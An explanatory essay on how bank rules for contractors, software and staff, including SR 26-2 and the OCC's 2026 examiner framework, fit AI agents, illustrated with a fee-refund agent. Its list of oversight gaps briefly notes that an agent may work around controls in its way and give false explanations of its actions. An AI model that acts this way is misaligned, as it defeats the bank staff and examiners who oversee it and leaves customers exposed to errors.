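# Applying rules for contractors, software and staff to AI: where the analogies fail

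## Three kinds of rule and what each assumes

Most of the rules that govern artificial intelligence (AI) in banks, law firms, hospitals and government offices were first written for outside contractors, software or human staff. Regulators later extended them to AI by analogy, treating an AI system as if it were one of these. This method is quick and often sensible, but each rule works only where certain facts hold, and those facts sometimes don't hold for AI.

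A customer writes to a bank to dispute a $40 fee, and an AI agent handles the message. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from someone, chooses its own steps and acts on other systems. Most agents run on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. The bank's agent reads the complaint, looks up the account, compares the fee with the bank's policy, decides to refund it, sends the money and writes back. This is ordinary work for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) lists processing refunds alongside sending emails and screening job applications.

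Whether the old rules fit depends a good deal on how much the agent does alone. If a clerk approves each payment before it goes out, she is "in the loop", and the old rules for clerks still fit, at least until she starts approving everything without reading it. If she only watches and can step in, she is "on the loop". According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the harder cases come when a human sets the goal and the agent both picks the means and carries them out.

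A bank supervisor could apply three kinds of rule to that agent. The bank probably bought it from another company, so it resembles a contractor's service. It is a computer program, so somebody should test it. And it does a clerk's job, so perhaps somebody should supervise it like a clerk.

Air Canada has already fought over this choice in a dispute about its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him to book first and claim a refund within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia found for Moffatt. Hsu (2024) discussed the case in *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, a speech he gave as acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. He noted that the airline's defence, which the tribunal rejected, treated the chatbot more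 like a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" than like a web page or an employee. Hsu granted that the argument sounds ridiculous, but he saw a manager's problem behind it. When a web page is faulty or an employee is incompetent, the company can work out who was at fault and prevent a repeat. With an opaque chatbot that runs on other companies' technology, it may not know where to start.

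### Contractors

Outsourcing rules let a regulated firm, such as a bank, hospital or law firm, hand work to a supplier while staying responsible for it. Banks call this third-party risk management. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published the current US version, *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, in the Federal Register in June 2023. It covers the relationship with a supplier from first contact to departure.

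Before signing, the bank investigates the supplier's finances, track record and security, the backgrounds of its key people, and the subcontractors it relies on. The contract then sets out what the supplier must do and how the bank will measure it, preferably without rewarding speed over accuracy. It typically gives the bank a right to audit, and it should also let bank examiners inspect the outsourced work. While the contract runs, the bank monitors the supplier, which has to report breaches and significant changes in its business. The bank can also end the arrangement, recover its data, and move the work to another supplier or back in-house. Throughout, the bank is as responsible for the refund as if its own clerk had handled it.

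The procedure needs a separate company that will share information about itself. The agencies foresaw that some would not. A bank that cannot get the information should record the gap, then look for other evidence, add controls of its own, or choose a different supplier. Many suppliers may offer refund tools, but far fewer offer the models underneath them.

### Software

Software rules deal with the product itself. The builder first writes down an intended use, the purpose for which the program will be tested and approved, such as deciding fee refunds of up to $50 on personal accounts. People independent of the builders then check whether the program does that, which is called validation. They run it on old complaints with known right answers, count the errors and try the awkward cases. If the results are good enough, the firm releases that version. For later changes, the builder records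 what changed, works out whether it could alter the results, and repeats the tests if so.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies heavily on this pattern. It sorts systems largely by what people use them for. An agent that screens job applicants is classed as high-risk, while another agent built on the same model may be subject to far lighter duties. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer of a high-risk system can either follow official EU standards, in which case the law presumes that the system conforms, or submit the system to a national authority for testing. The firm that uses the system must follow the developer's instructions, keep logs, and suspend the system if it has any reason to think a risk has appeared.

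A test result is useful only if the program in use is the one that was tested. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that such frameworks treat AI as a static object whose effects reach the world through a human user. The second assumption fails for the refund agent, which sends the money itself.

Testing a product can resemble examining a person. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for self-driving vehicles, and Reed and colleagues note that the scheme includes what is effectively a driving test for the car.

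### Staff

A bank controls a refund clerk without testing her on every complaint she might see. It checks her background and trains her in the fee policy and the law. In some jobs, a regulator or professional body must license her first. A supervisor tells her what she may decide alone, reads a sample of her decisions and discusses any unusual ones with her. If she does badly, she gets a warning and eventually loses the job. If she does something seriously wrong, she may lose any licence she holds, pay a fine or go to prison. Her supervisor can face consequences too, and in British finance a special regime makes named senior managers personally responsible for what happens in their area.

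Much of this depends on what the clerk understands and what she fears. A trained person can apply a rule to a complaint that nobody foresaw, and when she can't, she can ask. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) sorts the tools for managing human agents into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and he has doubts about using any of them on AI. He argues that a penalty deters by taking away something the wrongdoer values, and software does not by default value money or liberty. A developer could perhaps make the software care about its own funds, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law of agents exists to prevent. Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. They work on people who could do the job properly but are tempted not to, whereas AI agents often fail because they can't do the task.

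Each set of rules, then, depends on a fact about the thing it governs.

| Kind of rule | How it controls risk | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing rules | Selection, contract, audit rights, monitoring, exit | A separate firm does the work, and the bank and its regulator can inspect it |
| Software rules | Stated purpose, tests of a fixed version, control of changes | The product stays as it was when testers approved it |
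| Staff rules | Licence, training, supervision, discipline, personal liability | A person understands the rules and fears the sanctions |

Nothing stops a regulator from applying all of them to one agent.

### Who answers for the agent

The word "agent" has an older legal meaning, which causes some confusion. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example in which you tell your agent to send a document overnight, for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. Because you didn't name a courier, she has implied authority to choose any sensible one, even a $95 service over a $75 one. If she spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may have to cover the extra $50. She also owes you loyalty, so if you give her $10,000 to buy widgets and she finds them for $9,000, she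 can't keep the difference. A related rule, vicarious liability, protects outsiders by making an employer liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care.

Neither idea transfers neatly to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative 2006 summary of US agency law, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", although Kolt points out that the drafters qualified this with the words "at present". English lawyers have reached a similar conclusion. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed expert group, published a final statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026, and *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the reasoning. Vicarious liability requires a second person who is liable in the first place, and an AI system is not a person, so nobody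 can be vicariously liable for it. A firm can still be liable for its own carelessness, for an employee's negligent misuse of AI, or under a duty that it cannot hand to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely.

For the customer with the $40 fee this changes little, because she has a contract with the bank. A stranger with no contract is worse off. If a careless clerk causes him a loss, he can often recover from the employer without showing that the employer did anything wrong. If an agent causes the same loss, he has to find a careless human somewhere, or one of those special duties. (Some legal scholars think agency law can bend far enough to cover the difference.)

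The careless human is hard to identify because several companies are involved in the refund. A developer trains the general-purpose model, a large AI system that many firms build on for different tasks. A deployer builds the model into a product, here a customer-service tool. The user, here the bank, uses the product. Reed and colleagues add the recipient, the person at the receiving end who had no part in these steps. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer", which confuses many readers.

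Each company in this chain knows different things. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but doesn't know what a particular bank will do with it. The bank knows its customers and policies but may never hear about failures the developer found, often because the developer keeps them confidential. The deployer, which adapts the model for the bank, is often the smaller and less expert company. Some risks are unknown to all of them because they arise only when the parts of the system run together. Outsourcing rules apply to the chain through the bank's contract, which is usually with the deployer. That makes the developer something like a subcontractor, and the US bank agencies warn that subcontracting further lessens a bank's direct control.

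### Why regulators borrow

The most obvious reason to apply existing rules to AI is speed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned it under the EU's 2016 general privacy law. The AI Act did not become law until 2024.

Borrowing also lets an agency use powers it already holds. In a speech on the website of the OCC (2025), Rodney Hood, a later acting head of the agency, said its existing frameworks and guidance cover all technologies, including AI. An agency that takes this view needs no new statute, because its examiners can already enter a bank, ask for documents and demand changes. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK Taskforce similarly expects judges to adapt existing doctrines "incrementally by analogy".

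Another aim is to keep somebody accountable. The Dutch tax authority ran an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that it had not discriminated unlawfully, because no human had decided to discriminate, and it blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, which would have let any firm escape a duty by automating it. An organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output carries the regulatory responsibility.

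I would not call this reasoning wrong, and neither do its critics. It does get strained.

Hsu's test of good accountability is that the people who answer for an outcome should be the ones most able to change it, and he thought Air Canada was far less able to fix its chatbot than the company behind the underlying model. Reed and colleagues raise a legal difficulty. The law generally judges people's responsibility for their agents or machines by whether they could foresee the harm and what precautions they took, rather than holding them absolutely responsible. An AI agent's odder actions are hard to foresee. Reed and colleagues also describe an incentive for firms not to monitor their AI closely, because doing so creates evidence against them, and they can plead ignorance if they barely look.

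An oversight gap opens when a rule was meant to catch some conduct or risk and, in practice, nobody can or must check it. Several features of AI open such gaps, and the same ones turn up in finance, law, medicine and government purchasing:

- One general-purpose model serves many purposes, so no single intended use describes it.
- Its behaviour can change after testing, through the developer's updates or through what an agent meets in use.
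- The same request can produce different actions on different occasions.
- Nobody can reliably establish why it acted, and the explanation it generates may be false.
- Fines, dismissal and disgrace do not deter it as they deter people.
- It can act too fast, and in too great a volume, for a person to check each action.
- It can bring in other AI agents, and it may work around controls that stand between it and its goal.
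- A few developers train the leading models, and most regulated firms have little power to inspect them.
- Many firms rely on the same or similar models, so they can all fail in the same way at once, which is called correlated failure.

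## Bank rules for models, and why they left out generative AI

Banks were testing software used to make judgements long before they could buy AI agents. To estimate a new loan applicant's chance of default, for example, a bank uses a model, which is a formula fitted to data on its past loans. Banks use other models to value securities, spot suspicious payments and work out how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they need.

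In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued a general standard for these formulas, which bankers call SR 11-7 after its number in the Fed's series of supervisory letters. Banks were using more models by then, partly because regulators had changed the capital rules, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo. The financial crisis was another reason for the standard. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), a trade-press opinion article, says that before 2008 banks relied on models that underestimated how many losses would occur together in a severe downturn, and that too few independent people were in a position to challenge the results.

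SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year and for the board or its delegates to approve the policies annually. The Fed and the OCC also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their criticism. Officially the document was nonbinding guidance. But it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule.

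Banks found the guidance awkward to apply to AI. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the government to clarify how the guidance applied to AI and to close "AI knowledge gaps" among the agencies' staff. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, the Bank Policy Institute, another industry group, complained that examiners sometimes applied outdated expectations and that this made banks hesitant to modernise.

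### The 2026 replacement

The Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the old guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text is the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC sent it to national banks with its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew some 1997 advice on credit scoring.

A model is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The word "complex" is new, and simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet no longer counts. Neither does software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. A program that estimates the probability that a transfer is fraudulent is usually a model, but one that blocks every transfer above $10,000 is not.

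The agencies loosened much else at the same time:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No threshold, though the FDIC set one of $1 billion in assets when it joined in 2017 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Board | Approves policies and reviews them annually | No specific duties, only clear roles and accountability |
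| Models from a vendor | Obtain evidence of how the vendor built the model, validate it independently, plan for disruption | Understand the model, monitor it and check its results |
| Departing from the guidance | Consequences unclear | No criticism for that alone |

Examiners can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the broad legal standard behind most US bank supervision.

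### Checking a credit model

The technical core of the guidance is a set of checks done by people other than the model's supporters. For example, suppose a bank's model predicts that borrowers will default on 300 of 10,000 new personal loans, or 3%, within a year.

Before the bank uses the model, validators examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense. They read the builders' records to find out why the builders chose income and past arrears as inputs, which old loans they fitted the model to, and what they assumed about the economy. Theory helps less with some complicated models, so for those the agencies suggest measuring which inputs most affect the results, or comparing the model with another one.

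After a year the bank knows which borrowers defaulted, and validators can carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 loans, and 340 borrowers defaulted. Even a perfect model would rarely predict the total exactly, so the validator needs to know how much variation to expect from chance. If each loan has a 3% chance of failing, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 17. The 40 extra defaults are about 2.3 standard deviations above the prediction. If the model were sound, defaults would exceed its prediction by that much about once in a hundred years.

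That is suspicious enough to investigate, but it doesn't prove the model is wrong. A bank with a hundred sound models should expect one of them to look this bad in any given year. The validator would probably start by identifying the extra defaulters. If, for example, they all applied through a new phone app that attracted a kind of borrower missing from the old data, the builders would need to refit the model for that group. In the meantime, the bank can adjust the forecast by hand, which bankers call an overlay.

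Or the economy might have worsened. The standard deviation of 17 is correct only if borrowers default independently, which they don't when a large employer closes. Even a correlation of 0.001 between any two loans raises the standard deviation to about 57, which makes 340 defaults an ordinary year. Banks before 2008 made a related mistake on a much larger scale, using models that could be roughly right about the average loan but badly wrong about how many loans would fail together.

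Between these reviews, bank staff monitor whether the product, the customers or the market has changed, and whether the model still performs as it did when the bank approved it. People with enough knowledge, independence and authority to force a change should criticise the model throughout, which the agencies call "effective challenge". Criticism from a junior analyst who finds the 40 extra defaults but can't get the lending department to listen doesn't meet this standard.

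### Trying the same checks on an agent

The agent that refunds disputed bank fees might need 20 steps to deal with one complaint, counting every lookup and comparison. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a run with no mistakes is 0.99^20, or about 82%. So about 18% of runs would contain at least one error.

| Reliability of each step | Runs of 20 steps with at least one error |
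|---|---|
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |
| 99.95% | 1% |

The calculation is rough. Some errors are harmless, the agent may notice and correct others, and in practice mistakes tend to cluster, so fewer runs would be affected but each of those would contain more errors. Still, testing each step on its own would make the whole run look more reliable than it is.

The bigger difficulty for the bank guidance is that the agent produces a chain of actions rather than a prediction like "300 defaults", so it is unclear which action the validator should compare with an outcome, or what the outcome is. A loan matures and the borrower either pays or doesn't, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may just give up on her $40, in which case the bank's records will show a closed complaint. A run can also go wrong in the middle and still finish with the right refund. For example, the agent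 might have opened another customer's account by mistake before finding the correct one, which is a privacy breach.

The agent can still be tested. On 1,000 old complaints, an agent with a true error rate of 18% would make about 180 errors, give or take a dozen, so the statistics work as well as they do for loans. But experienced clerks first have to agree on the correct answers, and the test covers only the kinds of complaint that somebody thought to include.

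Rare and serious errors are much harder to rule out this way. If a bank wants to be 95% confident that its agent sends money to the wrong person less than once in 1,000 runs, it needs about 3,000 test runs without any such errors. If the developer then updates the underlying model, strictly speaking the count starts again. Regulators of medical devices have a similar problem with software that changes after approval. Credit models change too, but the bank usually decides when to change them.

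Conceptual soundness is also difficult to judge when another company trained the model for general use, on data the bank has never seen. Effective challenge is weaker too, because the bank's validators can restrict what the agent does but can't make the developer fix the model.

### Footnote 3

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, describing them in footnote 3 of SR 26-2 as "novel and rapidly evolving." Under the same footnote, each bank must still decide, through its ordinary risk management and governance, what controls suit any tool that the guidance does not cover.

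The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. It applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, because the model neither generates text nor acts by itself. If the bank adds a chatbot to explain refusals to customers, the guidance does not cover the chatbot. The less predictable system therefore gets less specific guidance, which looks odd but makes some sense if the tests do not fit it.

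The exclusion also leaves unclear boundaries. A lending agent might call the approved credit model, read the score and decide what to offer. SR 26-2 plainly covers the credit model but not the agent. If the agent misreads the score, or uses it for business loans when the bank approved the model for personal ones, there is some support for treating the mistake as a model problem, because the agencies warn that a sound model is risky when misused. But a bank could just as well argue that the mistake belongs to the agent.

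Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell read the footnote as leaving AI subject to the general expectations that apply to everything a bank does. The legal effect of the exclusion is therefore debatable. Even for an ordinary credit model, examiners will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. For generative AI, banks mostly lost a shared description of good work that a validator could show an impatient manager.

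In its April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk, particularly from generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) on 9 July, and there was no sign of it by early December. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported that the agencies had asked banks similar questions in March 2021, but that was before ChatGPT was released.

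### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC acted first, without the other agencies. On 4 November 2026 it issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for examiners who look at AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other everyday business. The title uses a term from an executive order, which had introduced "super intelligence" as the federal name for what was already called artificial intelligence in US law, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The document covers ordinary chatbots as well as agents. According to a footnote, the staff prepared it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

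The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners and creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will surely read it anyway. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework shows what examiners may look at.

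The OCC grouped sixteen components under six "pillars". For the refund agent they might work out like this:

- Purpose covers what the bank permits the agent to do, here refunds of up to $50. The bank may also record what the agent is not for, who can start it and which systems it can open.
- Risk is about the consequences of a wrong output or action. The bank can correct a mistaken refund, but it can't take back a customer's account history once the agent has sent it to a stranger.
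- Control means whatever prevents the agent from doing something unauthorised or unsafe. The payment system could refuse any refund above $50, regardless of what the agent requests.
- Oversight settles who watches the agent and which person is accountable for it.
- Resilience is the bank's ability to notice a failure, stop the agent and keep handling complaints, which probably requires a few clerks who still know how.
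- Assurance is the evidence that the controls keep working, including tests, logs, checks on suppliers and internal audit.

Some of the model guidance returns under "control". According to Morrison Foerster, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive", with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary and how far the bank depends on other companies' models. The OCC also has examiners consider rare events that could do serious damage, as well as average performance. This is relevant to the problem with the 3,000 test runs, though the framework sets no number.

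The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers, so that a bank can put its strongest controls where failure would do the most harm. The technical sophistication of the AI matters less than the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much power to decide and act the bank has given the system. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

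This improves on sorting by type of technology. The simple agent in that example might fall outside SR 26-2 on two grounds, as fixed-rule software and as an agent, but the OCC's approach still covers it. Other factors can include whether the bank can reverse the action, how sensitive the data are and how many other systems depend on the result. By those measures, a $40 refund is fairly harmless. The same agent would be rated riskier if the bank let it close accounts, even if its code stayed the same.

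The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to set a separate "risk appetite" (the amount of risk a board will accept) for AI. A bad loan is a credit risk whether a clerk or an AI agent approved it, and the people who understand bad loans work in the credit department. Handing AI to a separate team could easily leave them out.

However, the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, warns that category errors in supervision, such as grouping together things that behave differently, can compound over time. Its example is the early 2000s, when markets and regulators treated everything with an AAA credit rating as equally safe, from the bonds of solid companies to repackaged pools of risky mortgage debt. A bank that files its AI agents' mistakes under "operational risk", alongside server failures,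 could miss a pattern in those mistakes.

The more practical worry is aggregate risk. In SR 26-2, the agencies treat it as sound practice to assess ordinary models in aggregate, because several can share the same data or assumptions and fail together. In the AI framework, the OCC avoids implying that banks must do the same. Yet a bank could easily use one general-purpose model for refunds, fraud alerts and letters to borrowers, and a flaw in that model would affect all three. According to Morrison Foerster, internal reports may cover such concentrations, so an examiner has a reason to ask about them, but the bank has no clear duty to have the answer.

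### Do examiners need a standard?

The American Banker article contains the best-known complaint about the exclusion. It argues that the agencies were right to stop applying rules that did not fit, but created a danger by putting nothing in their place. Examiners will still want to know how a bank tests its agents and who challenges them. The article's test is whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call. The article also raises a problem that the old guidance, SR 11-7, never faced because it dealt with individual models that each had an owner. When one agent's output becomes another's input, an error can spread through several departments before anyone responsible for it notices.

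By the summer, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report from June. Banks had no agreed idea of what a good answer was. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

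According to Stanley (2026) in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, regulators have signalled that the technology moves too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, though banks still have to face the risks. This defence has some merit, since detailed instructions for testing the chatbots of 2023 would have been little use for agents that make payments. But rapid change is a better reason to revise guidance often than to have none, and the OCC seems to have accepted this by November, when it called its framework a "living document". The broadest parts of the model guidance, that a bank should know what a system is for and have somebody independent test it, are as sound now as they were in 2011.

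Others think regulators already have the tools. In January 2024, officials from the banking agencies and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said their existing legal powers were sufficient, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, worried that new legislation might damage those powers. Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, acknowledged in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that the recent federal guidance stopped short of rules, but argued that examiners have some tools to make sure the systems operate safely.

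They are right about the legal powers. An examiner can object to an agent that pays out money at random, whether or not it counts as a "model". It is less clear that examiners will use those powers before something has gone badly wrong. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported that in August 2026 the two agencies adopted new standards that point examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. But most of what an examiner can learn about an agent before it causes harm is process and documentation: the test results, the list of permissions, the logs and the name of the person in charge.

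A problem could fall below that bar and still harm many customers. If the refund agent handles 100,000 disputes a year, makes an error in 18,000 of them, and one error in ten costs a customer $40, then 1,800 people lose a total of $72,000 they were owed. No examiner would call that a material financial risk to a bank with $30 billion in assets. Consumer protection law still applies, but it helps those customers only if somebody discovers the errors.

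The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies in October to scrap the new limits on criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

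*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. State and national examiners now both have lists of questions, but a bank that bought its AI may struggle to answer them. SR 26-2 already accepts that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods to itself, and with a general-purpose model the bank may be two contracts away from the company that has them.

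## Bank rules for outside suppliers

A bank that can't see inside its supplier's AI can still use its contract with the supplier to demand answers. US banks negotiate these contracts using the 2023 guidance on third-party relationships. The banking agencies wrote that guidance for every kind of supplier, from payroll firms to cloud companies, so it covers suppliers of generative AI even though the model guidance leaves that technology out.

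ProSight's *Regulators Update Third-Party Risk Guidance*, a bankers' association news item, lists the stages as planning, due diligence, selection, contracts, monitoring and termination. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who has since become its vice chair for supervision, declined to support the guidance because she thought it lacked the clarity and tools that banks needed.

### Buying the refund agent

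Suppose a regional bank with $20 billion in assets wants an AI agent to handle disputed fees, and a small software company sells one. The company built the agent on a general-purpose model that it rents from a large developer, and the model runs on a cloud company's computers. The bank signs a contract only with the software company, which bankers call a "third party". The developer and the cloud company are "fourth parties", and anyone further back is an "nth party".

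Planning is fairly straightforward. The bank works out why it wants a supplier, what could go wrong, how closely to watch the supplier and how it would manage if the supplier failed. The agencies expect the most rigorous oversight where a supplier supports "critical activities", which include those with a significant effect on customers. Answering every complaint about a fee probably qualifies. The bank then adds the supplier to its inventory, which should be complete under the 2023 text in the Federal Register. But the inventory lists companies, so if the bank's fraud-alert supplier rents the same model from the same developer as the complaints supplier, the two products may look unrelated.

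The first problem arises in due diligence. The software company can send the bank its accounts, its security certificates and the results of its own tests, but it probably can't say what text the developer trained the model on. That matters because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes a large database of complaints about banks, which the developer may have used. If it did, and the bank tests the agent on similar complaints, the agent may do better in the test than on new ones.

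Banks report this problem often. In May 2026, four trade groups for banks and financial technology firms published *Third Party Risk Management* (Consumer Bankers Association, 2026), based partly on a roundtable with banks, suppliers, and current and former regulators. Participants included JPMorgan Chase, PNC and Anthropic, which develops general-purpose models. According to the report, banks may fail to get development records, test results or performance data from large suppliers, and with AI "even a vendor acting in complete good faith" may be unable to provide everything the rules envisage. The groups represent the buyers and might be expected to complain about suppliers, but Reed and colleagues, who have no such stake in banking, noted the same secrecy.

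The bank falls back on what the agencies allow in such cases. It records the gap, tests the agent on the bank's old complaints and caps the refunds. SR 26-2 has banks treat ordinary vendor models in roughly the same way. This is a reasonable way to learn how this version of the agent handles last year's complaints.

In its contract with the bank, the software company may well agree to audits and to reporting its own breaches, because it needs the business. It can't promise an audit of the developer, though, since it uses the model on the developer's standard terms. The bank has little power to change those terms either. The trade groups wrote that banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere" when a handful of companies supply the cloud services and the leading models. They added that in some cases a bank would face legal obstacles even in asking to read the contract between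 its supplier and the fourth party.

Banks can use the guidance itself in negotiations. When a supplier resists, the bank can point to the passage on audits or incident reports and explain that its regulator expects it to ask. This also helps with suppliers that aren't being difficult, because many newer technology firms don't know what a bank has to ask them, according to the Consumer Bankers Association report. After the negotiation, banks still become accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and have no real insight into, McKenzie writes in the opinion article *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (2026).

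Then the agent goes to work, and the developer updates the model.

The bank could take weeks to notice that an update had made the agent worse. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund in 2% of complaints, and clerks re-read 200 closed complaints a week. They should find about 4 wrong refusals. Because the number varies by chance, the bank investigates only when they find 9 or more, which would happen about one week in fifty if nothing had changed. If the update doubles the rate to 4%, the clerks should find about 8, and they will reach 9 in only about 40% of weeks. On average, the bank will take two and a half weeks to start investigating. At 100,000 complaints a year, the agent will by then have wrongly refused about a hundred more customers than it would have without the update. Clerks who re-read 500 complaints a week would catch the change in the first week about 70% of the time, but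 the extra work would reduce the savings on clerks that were part of the bank's reason for buying the agent.

Knowing when the developer was going to change the model would help the bank far more than extra clerks would, because it could run its old complaints through the new version first. Developers often let business customers stay on a fixed, dated version for a while before they retire it. But the software company, not the bank, decides whether to stay on the old version, and it may prefer the newer model because it is cheaper.

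The software company might also switch to another developer. In October, US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, Anand and colleagues reported. Our bank would have to ask its supplier, and the answer could change by the next examination.

Exit is the last stage. Hiring a different software company solves the problem if the fault lay with the company, but if it lay with the model, the next supplier may well rent the same one. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* raises a question that regulators and banks still have to answer about what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model, has an outage or a cyber incident, or becomes hard to replace. For refunds, a bank can fall back on a few clerks and a spreadsheet, but a bank that also uses the model to screen payments for fraud needs a stronger backup plan.

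### Who checks the developer

The trade groups mostly blame examiners for this, not the 2023 guidance. They like the guidance, partly because it tells banks to fit the effort to the risk. But they say examiners apply it as a fixed checklist, so a bank ends up doing as much paperwork on a minor supplier as on the one that runs its accounts.

The report describes examiners failing in opposite ways. Some demand documents that don't exist, and others miss risks because those risks appear only after the bank starts using the product. The report attributes this partly to incentives. An examiner who asks for too much suffers no consequences, while one who lets a serious problem through may damage their career. More training won't change those incentives.

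The groups propose instead that examiners judge a bank more by its "circuit breakers", the controls, contract rights and backup arrangements that let it spot a failure, cut off the system and carry on some other way. They argue that a bank with a tested shutdown plan and an incomplete file on its supplier is safer than one with a thick file and no plan. This seems right for mistaken refunds, but less so for errors that a bank can't reverse, such as a privacy breach. The groups also admit that tools for continuous monitoring are still immature.

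Two of their other requests are harder to accept together. They want the agencies to confirm that a bank need only check how its direct supplier manages subcontractors, not vet the subcontractors themselves. They also want examiners to stop criticising banks for failing to obtain information that suppliers won't sell or give them. Each request is fair to the bank, but the developer of the refund agent's model is a subcontractor, and nobody will provide the information about it. If the agencies granted both requests and did nothing else, a bank could record that it asked and got no answer, and the examiner would accept the record even though nobody had checked the model.

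The groups recognize this and suggest that banks report suppliers who refuse reasonable requests, so that the agencies can look for patterns and decide which suppliers to examine directly.

### The September 2026 proposal

On 11 September 2026, the three banking agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed replacing the 2023 guidance. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The new guidance would be nonbinding, like the old, and its wording may still change.

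The agencies argue that the 2023 text was "overly detailed", pushed banks towards paperwork and discouraged them from using newer companies by suggesting that these were riskier. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a young technology firm might have no long history, refuse visits to its offices or be unable to share some information, and a bank could still decide that other things make up for it. Examiners would concentrate on material financial risks and breaches of the law.

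Much of the detail would go, including the lists of points for banks to consider when they negotiate contracts or monitor suppliers. Supplier inventories "may be useful", but a bank could leave out low-risk relationships, such as those for clerical tasks or building security. Examiners would take account of a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and departing from the guidance would not by itself be grounds for action against the bank.

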